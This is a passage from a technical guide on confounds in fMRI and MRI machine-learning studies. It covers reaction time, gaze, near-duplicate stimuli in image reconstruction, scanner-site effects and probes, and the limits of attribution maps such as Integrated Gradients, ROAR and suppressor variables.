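Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, explained why decoding is especially vulnerable to such differences. A conventional analysis measures how much more active a region is in condition A than in condition B, and averages this difference over participants. If half of them find A harder and half find B harder, the effects of difficulty cancel out. A decoder trained separately for each person can use a difference in either direction to improve its accuracy, so averaging the accuracies doesn't cancel these effects.

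Suppose each participant's reaction times differ between two rules by half a standard deviation, in a direction that varies from person to person. By the same calculation as for head movement, reaction time alone identifies the rule in Φ(0.25), or about 60%, of trials. The differences average to zero across the group, but the average accuracy is still 60%. Todd and colleagues found something like this in their own fMRI data. They could apparently decode from prefrontal cortex which rule a participant was following, but not after controlling for reaction time.

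A diagnostic model learns one rule for everyone, so differences that vary in direction from person to person matter less, but consistent differences between patients and controls still matter. If patients respond more slowly, make more errors or give up more often, a model can appear to detect the disorder when it is detecting poor performance.

In *Cognitive Networks and Performance Drive fMRI-Based State Classification Using DNN Models*, Kucukosmanoglu, Garcia and colleagues (2024) used fMRI from 56 people to train two kinds of deep network to distinguish between five tasks and rest. Both networks did worse on sessions in which the participant had performed poorly.

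When the researchers shuffled the signal from different brain networks to see which mattered most, visual networks ranked highest. They concluded that the tasks differ mainly in visual processing. But the tasks also differed in what they displayed, which was coloured squares, emotional pictures, arithmetic or several moving objects. A model that recognised the display would give the same ranking, so the result does not show that vision is what distinguishes the mental states. The same ambiguity arises whenever visual cortex stands out in a model and the classes differed in what people saw.

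To prevent these problems, researchers can adjust the difficulty for each participant until accuracy and speed are similar in both conditions, and vary which button goes with which answer. If the data already exist, an analyst can train a classifier on reaction times, errors and button presses alone, as with the protocol table, and compare its accuracy with the brain model's. Repeating the brain analysis on trials with matched reaction times is a more direct test, but it uses less data.

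### Gaze

Where people look determines what reaches each part of the visual cortex, so gaze can reveal the condition too. In *Intra-V1 functional networks and classification of observed stimuli*, Ontivero-Ortega, Iglesias-Fuster and colleagues (2024) examined how much of their own decoding gaze could explain. They scanned 26 people looking at the letters E and U, each shown either as one large shape (global) or as a small one (local). The classifiers received only the correlations between points within V1, the primary visual cortex.

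They tried two kinds of classification. In specific classification, they held one property fixed, for example by training a model to tell a global E from a local E, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. In cross-classification, they trained a model to tell global from local with one letter and tested it with the other. Cross-classification of size worked under all three ways of processing the data. Cross-classification of letter identity, where they trained on one size and tested on the other, failed under two of them and was barely above chance under the third.

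The researchers then recorded the gaze of 18 other people who did the same task outside the scanner. They simulated V1 as a bank of filters that respond to edges, passed the stimuli through it along the recorded gaze paths, and converted the output into artificial fMRI signals. The specific classifications worked on these artificial signals, but both cross-classifications were at chance.

Eye movements over the letters could therefore explain the specific results, but not the ability to tell global from local across letters. The paper's abstract suggests more broadly that eye movements do not explain the changes in V1 correlations, but the simulation supports this only for the result that generalised across letters.

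Average gaze did not differ reliably between the stimuli, either in the eye-tracking experiment or in estimates from the eyeball signal in the original scans. The simulated specific classifications still succeeded. When the eyes move the same way over an E and a U, different edges cross the same part of V1, which is enough to produce different correlations. Matching average gaze between conditions is therefore useful but not enough.

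Asking participants to keep looking at a central mark reduces the problem if an eye tracker confirms that they do. Afterwards, a classifier trained on gaze alone shows how much information gaze provides, and a simulation like this one can show whether gaze and stimulus together would produce the result. In a diagnostic study, the relevant comparison is between the gaze of patients and that of controls, since the two groups may look at different parts of the same picture.

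### Test pictures that resemble the training pictures

Random order and a careful split by run do not help if the test stimuli are close copies of the training stimuli. This has been a problem in image reconstruction, where researchers try to recreate the picture a person was looking at from their fMRI data. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, re-examined two well-known methods, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and one by Ozcelik and VanRullen.

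Both methods use regression to translate brain activity into features that summarise a picture and its caption. A text-to-image model then draws a picture from those features. The original studies tested them on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 brain samples per person. Shirakawa and colleagues found that the dataset's pictures fall into only about 40 clusters, most of which can be described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test pictures come from the same clusters, and many closely resemble a training picture, including its layout.

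The researchers then applied both methods to Deeprecon, a dataset designed so that its training and test sets share no categories. The output still looked realistic but resembled the true pictures much less. Even when participants had viewed simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic images that had little relation to the shapes. An older method without text features worked on both datasets. Some of the same researchers had developed that method and collected Deeprecon, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

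In another test on the Natural Scenes Dataset, they removed a whole cluster of pictures, such as skiing, from training and then tested on it. They checked which of the 40 clusters the predicted features most resembled. For many of the removed clusters, it was never the right one, although guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The regression had learned to sort brain activity into the categories it was trained on, and it placed unfamiliar pictures in one of those.

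The algebra of linear regression explains why. For new brain activity, the predicted features ŷ are always a weighted sum of the features of the N training pictures:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N.

Brain activity sets the weights m, but it cannot add a direction that is missing from the training features y. If those features form a few tight clusters, the predictions stay near the space that the clusters span. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. Adding more pictures of the same kinds does not prevent it. In their simulations, new clusters became recognisable once the training set contained enough different clusters, and the number needed grew only in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. Predicting each feature from its own small set of voxels may also help, and *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) examines when this sparsity is enough for small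 datasets.

The usual score hides the failure. In pairwise identification, the analyst asks whether a prediction is closer to the true picture than to another picture from the test set, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and the model picks correctly with probability q when the two pictures come from different categories but only guesses when they come from the same one. Its expected accuracy is

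(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q.

With two categories and q = 1, this is 75%. With 40 categories and q = 0.9, it is 89%, although the model uses no information about a picture beyond its category. In the test with a cluster removed, pairwise accuracy often stayed above chance even where the model never identified the right cluster.

Showing only the best of several outputs can also make image reconstruction from brain activity look more successful than it is. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test picture and showed the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues followed the same procedure after shuffling each voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroyed the link between brain activity and picture, and still obtained convincing images. Takagi and Nishimoto later showed three images picked at random from five instead.

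*Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) found similar problems in the reconstruction of imagined pictures. It re-analysed a 2024 study and found that repeated runs of that study's algorithm on the same brain data gave noticeably different images. The reanalysis suggests that the published examples may have been better than typical.

Studies can prevent all this by holding out whole categories and searching the training set for near twins of each test picture. For finished studies, *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) recommends a null-signal control, which estimates how good the output looks when the input carries no information about the picture. A harder identification test also helps. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) estimates that with 100 sufficiently similar candidates, a genuine reconstruction would identify the right picture about 90% of the time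 and a spurious one about 1%, though both would look equally realistic.

A diagnostic study in which everyone watches the same film has a related weakness. A difference between patients and controls may depend on a few scenes in that film, and testing on new people who watched the same film would not reveal this. Showing some participants a second film and keeping those scans for testing would show whether the difference also appears with another film.

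## Measure how much the data and the model reveal about site and cohort

Sites differ in ways that protocol tables rarely record, including the receiver coil, the image reconstruction software and the clinics that refer patients. The site label is a proxy for all of these differences. Almost every shared dataset includes one, so an analyst can measure how much the scans and the model reveal about site without knowing which differences matter.

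### Measurement bias and sampling bias

Connectivity can differ between two sites because of measurement bias, which comes from equipment and procedure, or sampling bias, which comes from whom each site recruited. In an ordinary dataset each person visits only one site, so the two biases are hard to separate. A travelling-subject study sends the same people to every site, so any consistent difference between sites must come from measurement.

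Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, combined both kinds of data. Nine healthy men travelled to 12 sites in Japan and had a total of 411 resting-state scans. A separate dataset covered 805 people, each scanned at one of nine sites. Of these, 482 were controls and the rest had depression, autism, schizophrenia or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Each scan gave 35,778 correlations between pairs of 268 brain regions. In the 805 people, about a third of these correlations differed significantly between sites, even after a strict correction for the number of tests.

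For each correlation, the researchers fitted a linear model to both datasets at once. For someone who visited a single site, the model was

connectivity = average + measurement bias + sampling bias + effect of the disorder + noise,

and for a traveller it was

connectivity = average + measurement bias + that person's own deviation + noise.

Both equations use the same value for a site's measurement bias, so the travellers' scans determine it. Any other difference that distinguishes the site's participants counts as sampling bias. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimated effect across all the correlations, a measure of how far the effect typically moves a correlation.

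| Effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual travellers | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias, controls | 0.027 |
| Sampling bias, schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias, depression | 0.021 |

On average, moving a person to another scanner changed connectivity slightly more than having any of the three disorders did. The measurement bias was significantly larger than the effect of depression at 10 of the 12 sites, and larger than that of schizophrenia at seven. Estimation error inflates all these figures, especially for small groups such as the 48 people with schizophrenia, so the true effects of the disorders may be smaller than those in the table. All the autistic participants came from one site, so the figure for autism also includes that site's sampling bias.

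A large measurement bias does less harm if it affects different connections from the disorder. Yamashita and colleagues correlated the pattern of each site's measurement bias with the pattern of each disorder. The correlations averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and the highest was 0.31, between depression and the scanner at Showa University. This overlap is modest, but it means a scanner can make a healthy person's connectivity look slightly more or less like a depressed person's.

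The most important cause of measurement bias was the phase-encoding direction, a scanner setting that determines which way the image stretches near the base of the brain. Manufacturer came next, followed by receiving coil and scanner model. A standard correction for the stretching reduced the overall bias by only 3%. Phase-encoding direction therefore deserves its own column in the protocol table, although few people would think of it as a possible confound.

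The travellers looked at a fixation mark at every site, so the estimate of measurement bias excludes any effect of different eye instructions. The researchers kept the other settings as similar as the scanners allowed, so the bias is probably larger in ABIDE, whose sites never agreed on a common protocol. The model also assumes that a scanner shifts everyone's connectivity by the same amount, and data from nine healthy young men can't show whether this holds for patients.

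Yamashita and colleagues found that a model in which each site draws on its own subpopulation fitted the controls better than one in which sampling bias is due to chance. Bias due to chance would have a variance inversely proportional to the number of people at each site. The comparison used only six sites, and the difference in predictive accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.047). If the subpopulation model is right, scanning more people at the same few sites won't remove sampling bias, and a study needs more sites.

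### Newer repeat-scan studies

*Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a travelling cohort* scanned ten healthy adults on scanners from two manufacturers, on average five days apart. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people. The correlation averaged 0.22 for functional connectivity and 0.43 for structural connectivity, the brain's physical wiring. Functional connectivity also changes from day to day, so the scanners don't cause all of the disagreement.

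Repeat scans on the same machine show how much variation to expect without a change of scanner. The *ON-Harmony* project (*Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography*, 2026) scanned 20 people on at least six of eight scanners from three manufacturers, and about half of them also had repeat scans on one scanner. Across measurements from several types of MRI, results from different scanners agreed less well than repeats on the same one. Harmonisation, which adjusts data to shrink differences between sites, reduced this gap but did not eliminate it.

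In another 2026 study, Navarro-González and colleagues scanned the same 20 people on eight scanners and examined what happens to these differences inside foundation models, large networks that researchers train on many scans and then reuse for other tasks. According to a summary in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026), models trained on anatomical labels or age gave stable outputs across scanners, while models trained without such labels did not. A network's sensitivity to the scanner therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

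Individual differences remain detectable despite scanner effects. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) used simple comparisons of structural scans to identify whether two came from the same person, even when the scans came from different manufacturers' machines. For nine adults scanned at two sites, the area under the curve was above 0.986. Yamashita and colleagues likewise found that differences between individuals were the largest effect in their data. A scan can identify both the person and the scanner, so evidence that a model captures individual differences is not evidence that it ignores the site.

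### How to run a site probe

The procedure below for a site probe follows Rahbar, with additions for a network trained on diagnosis.

1. Take the features that the diagnostic model receives, and the output of each of its layers. For a network trained on diagnosis, use people whose scans it did not see in training.
2. Put 70% of these people in a training set and 30% in a test set, with the same mix of sites in each. Keep all of a person's scans together.
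3. Standardise each feature and train a logistic regression to predict site.
4. Calculate balanced accuracy on the test set by averaging the share of correct classifications over sites.
5. Convert it to the score d, and repeat with new random splits. Rahbar used 50 for the main results.
6. Repeat with a small neural network, in case the information about site is there but a linear classifier can't read it.
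7. Probe for diagnosis, sex and age in the same people.

The score corrects for guessing. With K sites,

d = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

with anything below 0 counted as 0. The correction matters because guessing is right half the time for two diagnoses but only a sixth of the time for six sites. It makes the scores roughly comparable, though not exactly.

A score d converts back to balanced accuracy as 1/K + d(1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes. Rahbar's site score of 0.810, from resting-state connectivity at six sites, corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 1/6 + 0.810 × 5/6, or about 84%. The diagnosis score of 0.293 corresponds to 0.5 + 0.293 × 0.5, or about 65%, and the sex score of 0.139 to about 57%.

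Running the probe on controls alone is also worthwhile, because if it still identifies the site, differences between patients and controls can't be the reason. But the controls themselves may differ between sites, and a probe can't separate this sampling bias from measurement bias. After Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from features of structural scans, the site score kept at least 95% of its value. Head movement and other unrecorded differences between people could still contribute, and ABIDE has no travelling subjects to settle whether they do.

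### Two controls and what they change

A high site score from a trained network has at least three possible explanations. The network may have learned to represent site during training, its architecture may preserve site information even without training, or site may already be obvious in the input. As controls, Rahbar recommends running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, and on the raw input.

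Rahbar applied both to structural scans from six ABIDE sites, using 546 people to compare the networks and 331 of them for the raw images. At the last layer, a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans scored 0.948 for site, and one pretrained on CT scans scored 0.926. The untrained copy scored 0.956, so pretraining does not explain the high scores. The raw images scored 0.95 even after Rahbar shrank them to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, each about 14 mm across. The highest score for age, sex or diagnosis at any layer was 0.41.

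The site signal was therefore in the scans from the start. Rahbar left the skull in the images and did not align the heads or correct uneven brightness, so the framing may account for part of the signal. More thoroughly processed scans could give a lower score.

The results of the controls also affect the choice of remedy. Different training data or a different objective might prevent a signal that training creates, but if the signal is already in the scans, researchers have to remove it deliberately or change the input. For a network trained on diagnosis, the most useful comparison is the site score before and after that training. A clear rise would suggest that site information helped the network predict diagnosis, though it wouldn't prove that the network relies on it.

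Rahbar's fMRI experiment passed the connectivity data through untrained layers instead of a pretrained network, then probed the result. For age, the measure is R², the share of variation in age that the probe explains.

| Input to the probe | Site (d) | Diagnosis (d) | Sex (d) | Age (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw correlations | 0.810 | 0.293 | 0.139 | 0.507 |
| After one untrained layer | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
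| After five untrained layers | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Site was the easiest thing to predict throughout. Rahbar concludes that random layers discard information about age, but I think the regression more likely removed it, because the sites recruited people of very different ages.

 

*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists ages for these six centres, with averages ranging from about 13 at Yale to 28 at Caltech. By a rough calculation from those figures, site alone explains about 30% of the variation in age. Features that still reveal site must therefore reveal something about age too, even where the regression scores zero. For the same reason, part of the 0.507 from the raw correlations may come from recognising the site.

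A high site score is also a poor predictor of whether a model will work on new datasets. Luu and Tuchinov tested eight ways of representing structural scans from 17 public datasets. A probe could identify the source dataset with a balanced accuracy of 84% to 95%, against 6% for guessing, and 26 simple image statistics were enough to reach 92%. They then trained classifiers to recognise the type of MRI image and tested them on a dataset left out of training. The source dataset was easiest to identify from *3DINO*, which also scored highest on this test, at 72%. It was almost as easy to identify from an untrained network, which scored only 49%.

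Luu and Tuchinov attribute the failures to the way each dataset represents the difference between image types. A rule learned from some datasets then points in the wrong direction in another. Their results also show why the controls need repeating for each model. An untrained copy of *3DINO* identified the source dataset 79% of the time, and a pretrained copy 95%, so for this model training did make the source easier to identify.

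### Site and diagnosis in two fMRI foundation models

Tao and colleagues probed two fMRI foundation models by training simple classifiers on their outputs, without changing the models themselves. *BrainLM* learned by filling in hidden parts of regional time series, and *SwiFT* learned by comparing sequences of whole-brain images. The data came from ABIDE I, the attention-deficit dataset ADHD-200, and FBIRN, which includes people with schizophrenia and controls.

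The table gives ordinary accuracy for logistic regression. The "guess" columns show the accuracy of always choosing the largest site or the larger diagnostic group, calculated from the participant counts that Tao and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Model | Site | Site guess | Diagnosis | Diagnosis guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200, 9 sites | BrainLM | 93.9% | 28.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| ADHD-200, 9 sites | SwiFT | 88.6% | 28.2% | 70.2% | 64.2% |
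| ABIDE I, 17 sites | BrainLM | 84.5% | 17.0% | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| ABIDE I, 17 sites | SwiFT | 88.7% | 17.0% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| FBIRN, 7 sites | BrainLM | 54.6% | 19.0% | 48.5% | 51.1% |
| FBIRN, 7 sites | SwiFT | 44.3% | 19.0% | 65.0% | 51.1% |

In ABIDE I, both models revealed the site very clearly and almost nothing about autism. Site was harder to identify in FBIRN, whose centres followed a standard protocol designed to reduce differences between sites. The centres also scanned patients and controls in nearly equal proportions, so *SwiFT*'s 65% for schizophrenia can't come from identifying sites with more patients, though it could still come from movement or medication.

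A site label can miss differences between batches scanned at the same site. Peking University contributed three batches to ADHD-200 with the same scanner and settings, yet the third formed a distinct cluster in *BrainLM*'s output. That batch contained only boys, who were older on average, but adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the clusters. Analysts should therefore probe for batch or scan date within a site as well as for site.

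Tao and colleagues also ran their analysis on ordinary connectivity. Relative to diagnosis, site accounted for much less of the variation in connectivity than in *BrainLM*'s output in all three datasets. They conclude that the foundation models amplify differences between sites. Without untrained copies of the two models for comparison, it is unclear whether the amplification comes from training or architecture.

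### How much could site alone help?

A model that identifies every scan's site correctly gains no accuracy from this if every site has the same proportion of patients. Counting the patients and controls at each site and guessing the larger group there gives the highest accuracy the model could reach from site alone.

Vidya and colleagues report the number of autistic participants and controls at each site for the 884 people from ABIDE I in their study. The University of Michigan had 48 autistic participants and 65 controls, so the best guess for everyone there is "control". Utah had 38 and 23, so the best guess is "autistic". Guessing the more common group at each of the 17 sites is right for 499 people (56.4%), while guessing "control" for everyone is right for 476 (53.8%). Knowing the site therefore adds 23 correct answers, far too few to explain the 98.2% accuracy that Vidya and colleagues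 report.

Ordinary accuracy can hide a shortcut when one group is much larger than the other, so it helps to calculate balanced accuracy too. If pₛ is the share of all patients who come from site s, and cₛ the share of all controls, the highest balanced accuracy that site alone allows is

½ + ¼ Σ |pₛ − cₛ|,

where the sum runs over all sites. With only two sites, this reduces to the earlier formula, ½ + ½(a − b), for a model that always reads the protocol correctly.

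The table shows the results of both calculations for ABIDE I, for ADHD-200, and for the people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and all the controls in Yamashita and colleagues' dataset.

| Dataset | Patients / controls | Always guess "control" | Guess each site's larger group | Highest balanced accuracy from site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE I | 408 / 476 | 53.8% | 56.4% | 55.0% |
| ADHD-200 | 272 / 488 | 64.2% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
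| OCD | 65 / 482 | 88.1% | 90.5% | 94.6% |

These figures are calculated on the same people who supply the counts, so a model tested on new people from the same sites would do slightly worse. In ADHD-200, two sites contributed only controls, 148 in all. *BrainLM*'s 65.4% for diagnosis is no better than the 67.0% achievable from site alone. *SwiFT*'s 70.2% is a little higher, but a three-point difference is weak evidence in a dataset of this size.

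In the OCD example, site and diagnosis are closely linked. All 65 patients came from one hospital in Kyoto, but only 52 of the 482 controls did. That hospital was the only one of the nine sites with a Philips scanner, and the only one where participants closed their eyes. A model trained on the pooled data could reach a balanced accuracy of almost 95% by recognising any of these differences, and its attribution map might well highlight visual cortex. Comparing the patients with the 52 controls from the same hospital would avoid the problem, but it would exclude most of the controls. Yamashita and colleagues left this site's participants out when they estimated the biases, because the site had not followed the common protocol.

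Tao and colleagues deliberately made diagnosis coincide with site. They took controls from one of the Peking batches and patients from the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore, and *SwiFT*'s output separated them with 100% accuracy. Accuracy was also 100% when the patients came from Peking and the controls from Baltimore, and when the task was to tell the two sites apart using controls alone. Within either site, accuracy for diagnosis was 72% to 77%, close to what always guessing "control" would give.

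### Site in combination with other features

In ABIDE I, site alone is a weak shortcut to diagnosis, but it could still help a model use another confound. Suppose two sites each scan 50 patients and 50 controls, and patients are more likely than controls to have their eyes closed at one site but less likely at the other. A model that can identify the site could then use eye state to help predict diagnosis.

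| | Patients with eyes open | Controls with eyes open |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Site B | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Neither site nor eye state alone predicts diagnosis here, because each site has equal numbers of patients and controls, and half of all patients and half of all controls have their eyes open. A model that can detect both classifies 80% of people correctly by treating open eyes as a sign of the disorder at site A and of its absence at site B. Real imbalances are unlikely to cancel out this exactly, but with 17 sites there are many chances for smaller effects of this kind.

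Information about the site can also help a model detect the disorder itself. Suppose a correlation averages 0.30 in patients and 0.20 in controls at one site, but 0.50 and 0.40 at another, because the scanners differ. A single cut-off of 0.35 would separate the sites rather than the diagnoses. A model that can identify the site can use a cut-off of 0.25 at the first site and 0.45 at the second. The difference between patients and controls may be real, but the model has no suitable cut-off for a third site.

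The small classifier trained on the protocol table should therefore take site as an input and be able to combine fields, as a decision tree can. In the example with opposite imbalances, a small decision tree that branches on site would reach 80%. A logistic regression without interaction terms would give both site and eye state a weight of zero, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the protocol doesn't predict the diagnosis.

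## Read the attribution map: what it can and cannot show

An attribution map is better evidence than a site probe of how a model uses information, because the probe measures only what information is available to the model. But the map doesn't show why a highlighted region helps the model predict the diagnosis.

### How Integrated Gradients works

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that brain researchers often use. It compares a scan x with a baseline b, such as the average control. The score for feature i is

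(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + a(x − b))/∂xᵢ da,

where F is the model's output. The calculation moves in a straight line from the baseline (a = 0) to the scan (a = 1). Along the way it measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in feature i. It then multiplies the average response by the distance between the feature's baseline value and its actual value.

Suppose a model takes two correlations, x₁ and x₂, and outputs F = 4x₁x₂. The average control has x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.4, and a patient has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.6. The response to x₁ is 4x₂, which rises from 1.6 to 2.4 along the straight line from the control to the patient and averages 2.0. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, 0.3, gives x₁ a score of 0.60. The response to x₂ is 4x₁, which averages 1.4, and x₂ changes by 0.2, so its score is 0.28. The scores add up to 0.88, which is the difference between the model's output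 for the patient (1.20) and for the average control (0.32).

With a baseline of zero for both correlations, each scores 0.60, and x₁ no longer stands out. Because the scores depend on the baseline, papers should report it. A baseline averaged over controls also reflects their scan conditions. In the invented study of 100 patients and 100 controls, 60 controls had their eyes closed and 80 patients had them open, so most patients differ from the baseline in eye state as well as diagnosis. If the model responds to visual connections at all, this baseline tends to raise those connections' scores.

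*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* derives integrated gradients from formal requirements meant to rule out artefacts of the attribution method. These requirements do not rule out artefacts in the data or the network. An acquisition confound is an artefact in the data, so a perfectly accurate map of a confounded model will highlight it.

Connectivity models need one more step, because their attribution scores are for connections and readers want scores for regions. The usual solution is to add up the scores of all of a region's connections, so each connection counts towards both regions it links. Closing the eyes strengthens connections between visual and somatomotor regions, so a model that uses these connections to detect eye state could highlight somatomotor cortex as well as visual cortex.

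### Changing the input and watching the output

In perturbation methods, an analyst changes part of the input and records how the output or the accuracy changes. For example, the analyst might set a region's signal to zero (occlusion) or shuffle one correlation across people (permutation importance). These methods need no gradients.

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, used occlusion to judge attribution maps on fMRI. They trained networks to recognise what people were doing or feeling, such as moving the tongue or feeling heat, in three datasets of 44 to 58 people. They set the highest-scoring voxels to zero, a few more each time, until accuracy fell to chance. Accuracy fell sooner with Integrated Gradients and similar methods than with most methods that measure only how sensitive the output is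 to each voxel. But the maps from the sensitivity methods looked more like the results of a conventional analysis of the same scans.

In that comparison, the maps that looked most biologically plausible generally described the model less accurately. A map's agreement with the textbook is poor evidence that the network works as the map suggests, though it can reassure readers.

Occlusion can also mislead, because a scan with a region set to zero may look unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs with a constant. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on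 the altered photographs reached 63.5%, which shows that most of the useful information had survived.

### Remove And Retrain

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to retrain after every removal, a procedure they called Remove And Retrain (ROAR). It goes as follows.

1. Train a model and calculate an attribution map for every item in the training and test sets.
2. Rank the features of each item by their scores.
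3. Replace the top 10% with an uninformative constant, such as the average, in both sets.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat with larger shares. Hooker and colleagues went up to 90% and trained five networks at each level, because training involves chance.
6. Do the same with features picked at random. A good map should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does.

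On photographs, Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of the input, did much better. Thomas and colleagues found a more favourable result for Integrated Gradients, but they used brain images and a test without retraining, so the two findings don't directly conflict. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry the maps are.

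In a brain study, removing the same connections from every scan is safer than removing each scan's own top connections. In the second case, the set of missing connections may differ between patients and controls, and the new network can learn the diagnosis from that difference.

Hooker and colleagues point out that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Eye state affects connections well beyond visual cortex, so a network could still detect it without any visual connections. Stable accuracy after removing visual cortex therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores eye state.

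The main limit of ROAR for anyone looking for a biomarker is that a confounded feature passes the test. Suppose only the visual connections predict the diagnosis in the invented study, and only because they reveal eye state. The network classifies 70% of people correctly. After the analyst removes those connections and retrains the network, accuracy falls to chance, 50%. Accuracy would fall by the same amount if the connections instead reflected an equally predictive feature of the disorder itself.

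ROAR shows that the labels are harder to predict without a feature, but not why the feature predicts them. The same limit applies to the ROAR results that Vidya and colleagues report for autism.

### Features that only cancel noise

A region can also stand out even if it is identical in patients and controls. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) why the weights of a linear model can't be read as a map of the signal. A model may give a large weight to a feature unrelated to the diagnosis, called a suppressor variable, because it helps to cancel noise in another feature.

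*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a minimal example in which x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. Here is that example with four people.

| Person | Disorder | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Control 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

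No cut-off on x₁ alone classifies more than three of the four people correctly, and x₂ has the same values in both groups. The rule x₁ − x₂ classifies all four correctly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so by weight size the noise channel looks as important as the channel that contains the disorder.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem. With the average control as the baseline (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1), Patient 1's attributions are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the noise channel gets all the credit. Patient 2's are 2 and −1. Averaging the absolute values over the two patients gives 1 for each feature. x₂ also counts as important under ROAR, because accuracy drops from 100% to 75% without it.

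Many attribution methods give importance to suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists several popular ones, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same result for permutation importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested common methods on artificial data where the informative features were known, and many performed poorly once suppressors were present.

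Crediting x₂ is reasonable as a description of the model, which uses it, but it is an error if the aim is to find where the disorder affects the brain. For that purpose, Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the table this gives 0.25 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which correctly credits only x₁. Their derivation covers linear models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* extends the approach to non-linear ones.

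A suppressor's weight depends on how well it measures the noise. If x₂ also contained an unrelated error with the same variance as the noise, the best linear rule would give x₂ half the weight of x₁.

Something similar could easily happen with fMRI. Suppose a disorder raises one frontal correlation, while drowsiness raises that correlation and many visual ones. Patients and controls are equally drowsy, so drowsiness is not a confound. The best rule for telling the groups apart still subtracts a visual correlation from the frontal one to remove the effect of drowsiness, so visual cortex appears on the map even though it doesn't differ between the groups.

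A quick check is to compare patients and controls on the highlighted feature alone. If the groups don't differ, the feature may be a suppressor, or it may help only in combination with another feature, as eye state did in the example where its meaning depended on the site. If the groups do differ, the feature may still be confounded. Haufe and colleagues' covariance doesn't help detect this, because when a model detects eye state, its output varies closely with the visual connections.

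### What confounds look like on a map

Some confounds show up in specific regions of an attribution map. Eye state should appear mainly in and around visual cortex. In whole-head images it may also appear in the eyeballs, since software can tell from them whether the eyes are open. The edge of the brain is a third region where a confound may appear, and the best evidence for this comes from structural scans.

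In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of skull-stripping, a routine step in which software deletes everything outside the brain. They used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 controls of similar age and sex, and kept all of a person's scans in the same part of the data split. They prepared each scan with and without the skull, both in greyscale and in pure black and white at three brightness thresholds. Converting the scans to black and white removed the contrast between grey and white matter. They trained a small network on each of the eight versions up to 30 times, with different splits and starting weights.

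| Input | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy after skull-stripping |
|---|---|---|
| Normal grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

At the lowest threshold, accuracy on the stripped images was 78.1%, so removing nearly all their texture reduced accuracy little or not at all. On the heat maps for stripped scans, the highest scores lay mostly along the boundary of the brain. The maps for ordinary stripped images resembled those for black-and-white stripped images (correlations of 0.51 to 0.58) far more than those for unstripped images (0.13 for normal grey levels). Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the outline that skull-stripping creates.

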